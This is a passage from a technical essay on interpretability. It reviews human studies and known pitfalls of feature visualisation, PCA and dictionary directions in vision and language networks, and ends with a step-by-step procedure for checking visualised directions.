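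PCA can also create regular patterns. Suppose a layer has detectors for stripes at evenly spaced orientations, and all orientations are equally common. The covariance of two detectors then depends only on the angle between them, so the principal components are waves. In one component, the weights rise and fall once across the full range of orientations, with vertical stripes at one end of the component and horizontal stripes at the other. In another, the weights rise and fall twice, which puts vertical and horizontal stripes together at one end and both diagonals at the other. Both components might look orderly, but the second groups orientations that the network detects separately. *From Neurons to Neutrons* cites several studies in which PCA produced oscillating components from data that did not oscillate.

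Results from an image generator are less favourable to PCA. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) took the top five components for each of four concepts and generated images with one component removed at a time. Most components were hard to interpret, and removing them did not change the test images consistently. This suggests that leading components are not reliably meaningful, but the evidence is again limited, because the paper used PCA as a baseline for its own method and judged the images by eye.

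### Photographs and synthesised images

Dey's participants saw patches of photographs, so their answers concern the directions, not feature visualisation. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested feature visualisation itself on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They examined whether seeing images that strongly activate a channel helps people predict how it will respond to new photographs.

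In each trial, the participant had to choose which of two new photographs strongly activated a channel. In two of the three conditions, the photographs appeared between two sets of nine reference images. One set strongly activated the channel, and the other activated it as little as possible. The reference images were photographs in one condition and synthesised images in the other. The researchers made the synthesised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*, maximising the channel's average activation over all positions. The third condition had no reference images.

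| Experiment | Reference images | Synthesised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, 23 participants | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, 23 participants | 1 strongest | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The synthesised images helped, since accuracy without references was close to 50%. Photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

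Expertise made no significant difference. Using channels that had looked particularly interpretable in *Feature Visualization* instead of random ones also made no significant difference. This partly answers the criticism that published visualisations are unrepresentative. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesised images were, and a few found them exhausting to understand.

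One might object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the participants were predicting responses to photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to know how a network responds to photographs. This is a good defence of the task, but the task does not measure how well an image separates a pattern from its usual surroundings. If wheels always appear with roads, an optimised image that shows only wheels will not help participants score higher.

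The channel objective may also have made the synthesised images less helpful, since it tends to repeat a pattern across the image. Borowski and colleagues suggest that later work test synthesised images for single neurons and for combinations of units. Until someone does, it is uncertain how well a basis that works with photographs would work with synthesised images.

### Larger tests and harder questions

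*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. It tested 84 randomly chosen units in each network. It also repeated the comparison of photographs with synthesised images in all but the two vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted way to synthesise images, and photographs helped more in every network compared. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% for all nine networks, and no newer network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

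The researchers then made the task harder by choosing two new photographs that were less extreme, starting with the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, instead of the extremes of its range. They kept the reference images the same. Accuracy dropped sharply for the two networks they tested this way, a ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. On a harder version of the task with synthesised images for the ordinary ResNet-50, participants did little better than chance.

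The harder questions matter because ordinary strong activations are far more common than the very highest ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest activations account for a very small percentage of its causal effect on the network. Inputs that cause lower activations often look very different and can't be reliably predicted from the highest activations. A test based on the most activating images can therefore show that people recognise the pattern that activates a neuron most, without showing that they understand most of what the neuron does. The same may be true of other directions.

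Zimmermann and colleagues state that their approach assumes features line up with individual units. They take participants' above-chance performance as a sign that the assumption is not entirely misguided, but acknowledge that the result does not rule out other ways of representing features. Their finding that larger networks are no easier to interpret therefore applies only to the neuron basis. A larger network could have clearer features but spread them over more channels, and a test of single units would not detect the improvement.

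### Neurons and non-negative directions

Colin and colleagues tested this possibility with the same kind of task. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, and selected 80 neurons from each network. Each participant saw images for either neurons or dictionary directions, so no participant could compare the two.

The researchers paired every neuron with a direction in four steps:

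1. They found the 300 photographs that activated the neuron most.
2. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of the neuron's whole layer on those photographs, which gave ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.
4. They ranked 2,900 photographs by their activation along this direction and chose reference images from the ranking.

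Suppose a neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the 300 photographs that activate it most include 200 of cats and 100 of cars. Factorisation might find one direction for each. The researchers would keep the cat direction, and participants would see nine cats instead of a mixture.

The first experiment, on ResNet50, showed that participants could solve the task without knowing what a neuron detects. For example, if the strongly activating photographs showed birds and the weakly activating ones showed monkeys, participants could reject the monkeys by category alone. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating photographs from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. When ImageNet's labels gave too few matches, they used broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They used this version of the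 task again in the third experiment, on VGG16.

| Network | Semantic cues | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Not controlled | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| ResNet50 | Controlled | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| VGG16 | Controlled | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. For ResNet50, controlling the semantic cues almost doubled the gap, from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. We would expect this if category cues had helped participants with neurons whose images had no clear common pattern.

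Because guessing gives 50% accuracy, the raw percentages understate the differences between neurons and dictionary directions. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, an accuracy of $a$ means that they recognised it in a fraction $2a - 1$ of the trials. For ResNet50 with controlled cues, this gives 52% for neurons and 70% for dictionary directions. For VGG16, it gives 54% and 63%.

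Colin and colleagues also measured how much the network's decisions depend on these directions. For each direction, they multiplied its activation by the sensitivity of the class score to it, then averaged the result over the 300 images that activated it most. Dictionary directions were about as important as their paired neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more important in VGG16. So choosing clear patterns that the network ignores does not explain why the task was easier.

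But it could partly result from choosing a narrower pattern. In the invented example, the cat direction is easier to recognise because it leaves out the cars, but studying only this direction would miss a third of the neuron's top images. Grouping the 300 photographs by similarity, for instance with K-means, might also produce more consistent reference images. The study did not test K-means, PCA or random mixtures of the ten directions. It provides good evidence that another direction often separates what a neuron mixes, but it doesn't show that non-negativity is the reason.

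The dictionary's advantage over neurons appeared to grow with depth, but the evidence is only suggestive. Accuracy for dictionary directions correlated significantly with layer depth, at 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. This difference in significance does not establish that the correlations themselves differ. They are about 1.7 standard errors apart in ResNet50 and 1.0 in VGG16, if the two conditions are treated as independent. A growing advantage would make sense if later layers combine more patterns in each neuron.

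### How the basis affects comparisons between networks

In Colin's experiments, ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when measured on neurons, but ResNet50 scored higher on dictionary directions, at 85.1% against 81.5%. Colin and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Zimmermann's group, which replaced human participants with a program that predicted the answer from the similarity of the images. That study tested only neurons, and VGG16 scored higher, at 89.27% against 87.40%.

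The reversal therefore comes partly from comparing different studies. In Colin and colleagues' data, VGG16 led ResNet50 on neurons by less than one percentage point, and the difference was not significant. The evidence for ResNet50's lead on dictionary directions is moderate. They report $z = 2.14$ and $p = 0.016$, which corresponds to a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The two networks were also tested with different participants and different samples of units, spread over 43 layers in ResNet50 and 11 in VGG16.

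The proposed explanation is that ResNet50 has more superposition, which makes its neurons harder to interpret than its features. To test this, Colin and colleagues measured how far each dictionary direction is concentrated on a few channels. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ channels, the score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1},$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The score is 1 if only one channel has a non-zero weight and 0 if all channels have equal weights.

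The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a statistically significant difference. In a layer with 512 channels, a direction that weights some channels equally and ignores the rest would score 0.40 if it used about 195 channels and 0.45 if it used about 166. The average direction in both networks is therefore a mixture of many channels.

This supports the claim that single neurons are a poor fit for both networks, but it is weak evidence about superposition. A layer could have as many features as channels and still get a low score if the features were rotated away from the channel axes. Factorising a layer's response to 300 photographs into ten directions also does not show how many features the layer represents. The comparison shows that a ranking based on neurons may not hold in another basis, whether or not superposition is the cause.

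Colin and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. They inspected the trials and found that their control had only partly removed the semantic cues. They fitted each dictionary to one neuron's top photographs, so dictionaries fitted to a layer's full range of activations might give different results. They also tested only two networks.

### What the two comparisons leave untested

In both Dey's and Colin's studies, people could often find more order in other directions than in neurons. But Dey's participants judged the whole range of an axis, including the middle, while Colin's judged whether images near the top shared a pattern, so a direction can pass one test and fail the other. The fur and wheels component, for example, may order images sensibly across its range but have a confusing mixture of photographs at the top.

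Colin's result is no substitute for a test of principal components, because non-negative matrix factorisation does not produce a decorrelated basis. Dey and colleagues tested decorrelated directions, but AlexNet is the only network in which they measured how well people could interpret them. Readers can judge components from two ResNets and a vision transformer in their interactive demonstration, but this is not a controlled comparison.

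Both studies used real photographs or parts of them, so neither shows which basis gives the clearest optimised images. The gap could be smaller with optimisation, because an image optimised for a polysemantic neuron may show only one of its patterns and look coherent. It could also be larger if a principal component's many positive and negative weights are harder to satisfy. Borowski's task could settle the question if participants saw optimised images for neurons, principal components and dictionary directions from the same layers, made with the same objective and settings. Running it on a large scale would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units alone would cost around $25,000.

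## Checking that a visualised direction means what it seems to mean

Researchers usually have to judge for themselves what each direction represents from a set of images, because few can run a study with hundreds of participants for every layer they examine. A clear image can mislead them, but they can catch many of these errors with simple measurements.

### Images outside the range of real photographs

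Gradient ascent can push an activation higher than any photograph does. Suppose no photograph scores above 10 along a direction, but an optimised image scores 40. The pattern in that image may have little to do with what raises the activation from 0 to 10.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two patterns are unrelated. In one layer of a ResNet-50, they changed each unit's activation $y$ to

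$$\bar y = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(\bar\theta \cdot p + b),$$

where $p$ is the input patch and the filter $\bar\theta$ combines the unit's own filter with a strong, unrelated pattern. They made $b$ so negative that the extra term stayed at zero for photographs, and the network's accuracy did not change. Optimisation pushed the term above zero, and the unrelated pattern then took over. All 512 units in the layer produced nearly the same image.

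A small classifier added to GoogLeNet also fooled feature visualisation. The classifier is 99.5% accurate at distinguishing photographs from images under optimisation, and its output switches a unit between two behaviours. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs can therefore have a doughnut as its optimised image. Modifying the whole final layer in this way reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

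Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such circuits, but optimised images often activate their units far more strongly than photographs do, and the first trick relies on that gap. The gap varies. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images, Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap, and some photographs activated units slightly more than the optimised images did. In *VITAL*'s comparison on an ordinary ResNet-50, standard Fourier images usually activated a neuron less than its top photographs.

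It is therefore worth running each finished image through the network and comparing its $h \cdot v$ with the values for photographs. If the image's value is higher than all of them, the researcher can stop the search earlier, for instance at the 99.9th percentile of the photographs' values, and see whether the same pattern is already visible. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ should also have a length typical of photographs, since an image can have a normal value along $v$ and still be extreme in other directions.

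Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified GoogLeNet. They optimised images for ten class units in the final layer, where each unit's intended meaning is known. They then compared the activations these images produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

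Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the low scores, because photographs from NINCO, a collection with none of ImageNet's classes, were much more similar to other photographs of their own class through most of the network. The researchers conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which seems too broad a conclusion from a test of one method on one network. The test compares whole layers, so an image that repeats a pattern or leaves out the usual background may score poorly even if the pattern is correct. Still, the scores are also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good image of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

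A researcher can adapt this test to a hidden direction by replacing the class with the photographs that most excite the direction. A low score suggests that the image excites the direction by an unusual route. A high score is weaker evidence, because an image of realistic cows on grass will pass even if the direction responds only to the grass.

### What the maximum leaves out

Even a perfect search finds only the extremes of a function. Take an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two possible activations:

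$$f(x) = x_2, \qquad g(x) = 1 - x_1.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have a minimum of 0 at (1, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (0, 1), so these two images could represent either function. But the functions differ at (1, 1), where $f$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, doesn't guarantee that you can predict the activations for other images better than by always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so it is compatible with Borowski's finding that people predict activations better than chance.

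Optimising from several random starts would distinguish the two functions in this example. Gradient ascent on $f$ never changes $x_1$, so the finished images agree on $x_2$ and differ on $x_1$, while the reverse is true for $g$. Whatever varies between the finished images probably matters less to the direction. More starts cannot solve the problem completely, because two functions can share many local maxima and still differ elsewhere.

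If the difficulty comes from complicated functions, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, people tended to understand a unit less well when the gradient turned more sharply in the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36). But how far the whole search path departed from a straight line had no relationship with how well people understood the unit (0.02), so these measures are not yet a good way to decide which images to trust.

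### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Supporters of feature visualisation have argued that it separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If so, the images should help people predict how changing a photograph affects the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on channels from nine layers of GoogLeNet in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

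In one experiment, online participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered, and had to choose the copy with the higher activation. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants also saw either nine reference images or none, and each condition had 50 participants.

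| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthesised | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |

The synthesised images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Simple rules that use no reference images did almost as well. Choosing the copy that left the main object most visible scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the least varied pixels. The participants' scores are unlikely to reflect low effort, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher.

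The task may understate what people learned, because a square of fixed size can miss part of the relevant pattern. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the effects of the two squares differed more. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that optimised images are especially good at revealing causes.

Researchers can also use the same intervention as a check, without participants. If an image suggests that a direction responds to wheels, the researcher can cover the wheels in ten new photographs, then cover an equal area elsewhere in each, and compare the drops in $h \cdot v$. If the location made no difference, covering the wheels would cause the larger drop in at least nine of the ten photographs only about 1% of the time.

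### Patterns that change with the dataset

A consistent set of examples can mislead, though looking at photographs alongside the optimised images is still useful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found directions that look meaningful on several datasets but seem to mean something different on each. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and took the 768 numbers that represent each sentence in the final layer. For each direction, they looked at the ten sentences whose representations had the highest dot product with it.

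The top sentences for neuron 221 showed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and each pattern would have been convincing by itself. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Without the comparison to random directions, the 80% for neurons would have looked like strong evidence that neurons are meaningful. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four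 collections.

An arbitrary direction can look coherent because sentences in the same cluster of activation space resemble one another. The direction only has to point roughly towards a cluster to have similar top examples. Suppose one dataset has a cluster of questions about songs at (4, 0), another has a cluster of sentences about battles at (0, 4), and everything else in both lies near the origin. Both clusters have a coordinate of 2.83 along the sum direction $s = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$. The top examples for $s$ are therefore all about songs in the first dataset and all about battles in the second, although $s$ represents neither topic.

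Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could distinguish most of the collections by their activation vectors, and the patterns annotators noticed came mainly from sentences close together in activation space. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. On Quora, the most distant 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, though the illusion persisted without those sentences.

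The whole range of activations gives a better test. The researchers divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of a word and a neuron showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across four collections, so BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning, but most of the trends were specific to particular collections.

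The problem may be milder in image classifiers. In AlexNet, Bau's random directions matched far fewer concepts than the channels did, whereas in BERT random directions looked as meaningful as single neurons. But principal components carry an additional risk, because they are computed from a dataset. Using the same photographs as examples can make a component look more general than it is.

### Directions that the network does not use

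A direction can have a clear image and consistent photographs and still have no effect on the network's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network takes one number $x$, computes three channels and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

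Channel 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Channel 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Channel 3 carries the input to the output. An image for channel 1 might look just as clear as one for channel 3, but ablating channel 1 would not change the output.

For a direction that mixes channels, such a test can give the wrong answer. Makelov and his co-authors study subspace patching, which runs the network on two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and replaces $B$'s coordinate along $v$ with $A$'s:

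$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v.$$

Let $A$ be the input 5, $B$ the input 1, and $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The activation vectors are $h_A = (5, 0, 5)$ and $h_B = (1, 0, 1)$, so patching adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. It looks as though $v$ carries the input, although $v$ doesn't include channel 3. The difference in channel 1 has activated channel 2, which is otherwise never active.

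Ablation has the same weakness. For the input 4, removing $v$ from $(4, 0, 4)$ leaves $(2, -2, 4)$, and the output falls from 4 to 0. Removing channel 3 would have the same effect on the output. But removing $v$ also sets channel 2 to −2, a value it never takes on real inputs because a ReLU's output can't be negative. We can detect the problem here by comparing each channel's value after the intervention with its normal range.

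Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. In one layer, they searched for a direction that would make the model switch names when patched, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct name fell. They compared this with the effect of patching a direction in the residual stream, through which the information has to pass.

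| What they patched | Layer inside a block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later weights cancel or mostly ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The complete activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. For the layer inside the block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that has no effect by itself, and replacing the whole vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. There was a direction that worked even after that layer's weights were replaced with random numbers.

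In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that real activations often vary along directions that later weights cancel, and that a good explanation may include such variation. They also note that patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as failing to find any relevant structure.

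Their calculation with the three-channel network shows a weakness in the test. Channel 3's direction is the correct one, but if we remove its cancelled part and patch along the remainder without rescaling it, only 20% of the effect survives. For the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, 40% survives. If we rescale both remainders to length 1, each has the full effect. So a large drop is a reason to suspect that a direction is misleading, but doesn't prove it. In GPT-2, the results for the complete vector and the random weights are more convincing.

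Principal components have some protection against this problem. Suppose $v$ is a component with variance $\lambda$, and $u$ is a unit vector along which the activations have a small variance $\varepsilon$. Since $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|u \cdot v| = \frac{|u^T \Sigma v|}{\lambda} \le \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}}{\lambda} = \sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda}.$$

A principal component with variance 1 has a dot product of at most 0.1 with any direction of variance 0.01, and it cannot include a channel that never varies. Directions found by searching for a large effect on the output have no such limit. A principal component can still include channels that later layers ignore. In the three-channel network, the first component is $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$, which gives equal weight to channels 1 and 3. Ablating this component would show that it matters as a whole, but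 it would not show that everything in its image matters.

### When a plane is stable but its axes are not

Principal components with nearly equal variances can rotate a lot between samples, but the space they span may still be reliable. Suppose we add a third uncorrelated channel, with a variance of 0.20, to the earlier example of two uncorrelated channels with true variances of 1.01 and 0.99. We split the photographs in half, and by chance every pair of channels has a covariance of 0.01 in one half and −0.01 in the other.

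As before, this error turns the first two components by 22.5 degrees, because the angle $\theta$ satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 0.02/0.02 = 1$. They turn in opposite directions in the two halves, so the two estimates of each component are 45 degrees apart. The third channel has a much smaller variance, so the same error tilts each of the first two components towards it by only about $0.01/0.8$ radians, or 0.7 degrees. Together, these tilts turn the plane by about 1 degree in each half, in opposite directions, so the two planes are only about 2 degrees apart.

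To measure this in a larger layer, let the columns of $V_k$ and $V_k'$ be the first $k$ directions from each half. Their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert V_k^T V_k' \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared dot products between all pairs of directions, divided by $k$. It is 1 if the two sets span the same space. For a single direction, it is the squared cosine.

| What we compare between the halves | Overlap |
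|---|---|
| First component | 0.50 |
| Second component | 0.50 |
| Plane of the first two components | 0.999 |
| Third component | 0.999 |

An image for the first component alone would be largely arbitrary here. It would make more sense to visualise directions all around the plane, for instance every 45 degrees, and describe what the images have in common.

The overlap needs a baseline, because two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $k/n$. With 512 channels, this average is 0.02 for 10 directions but 0.78 for 400. A high overlap between two large sets of directions is therefore weak evidence that the sets are related.

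### A checking procedure

The following procedure works for channels, principal components, singular vectors and learned dictionaries. The early steps are quick enough to apply to every direction, and the later ones can be reserved for directions that support an important claim.

1. Make images from about ten random starts for $v$ and, if its coordinate can be negative, also for $-v$. If a second pattern appears in a fifth of runs, ten runs will miss it 11% of the time and five runs will miss it 33% of the time.
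2. Compare each image's activation with the range for photographs. If it is far outside, repeat the search with a lower limit.
3. Look at photographs from every tenth of the activation range, with extra examples from the top 1%. Write down what the direction seems to detect, then use that description to predict which of some new photographs will score higher. Cover the relevant part in a few of them.
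4. Recompute the directions on a second random sample and match them with the originals by absolute cosine. If individual directions change, calculate the overlap between groups with similar variances. Then repeat the comparison on a different collection of photographs, since two samples from ImageNet share its peculiarities. Channels and singular vectors of the weights don't need recomputing, but their example photographs do need this second collection. Sparse autoencoders also need retraining from a different random seed.
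5. Mix in images for random directions as a control and have someone describe them all blind. With 20 images of each kind, a difference between 80% and 50% coherent is only about two standard errors, so smaller samples can settle very little. For principal components, include random rotations of the leading components. Random directions from the whole space test whether the leading subspace is special, while rotations within it test whether the components are the right axes.
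6. Ablate the direction by setting its coordinate to the average, and compare the effect with that of removing random directions of similar variance. Check that the remaining channel values are ones that real images produce. The effect should also fit the image: if the direction seems to detect wheels, the scores for cars should fall more than those for birds.

A direction that fails one of these checks may still be useful. If removing it has no effect on the output, its image can still show what the layer responds to, though not what the network relies on. If its meaning changes with the dataset, a description may still be accurate for one dataset. Geirhos and colleagues recommend always combining feature visualisation with other methods, and using it to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. In practice, this means using the image to make predictions for steps 3 and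 6.
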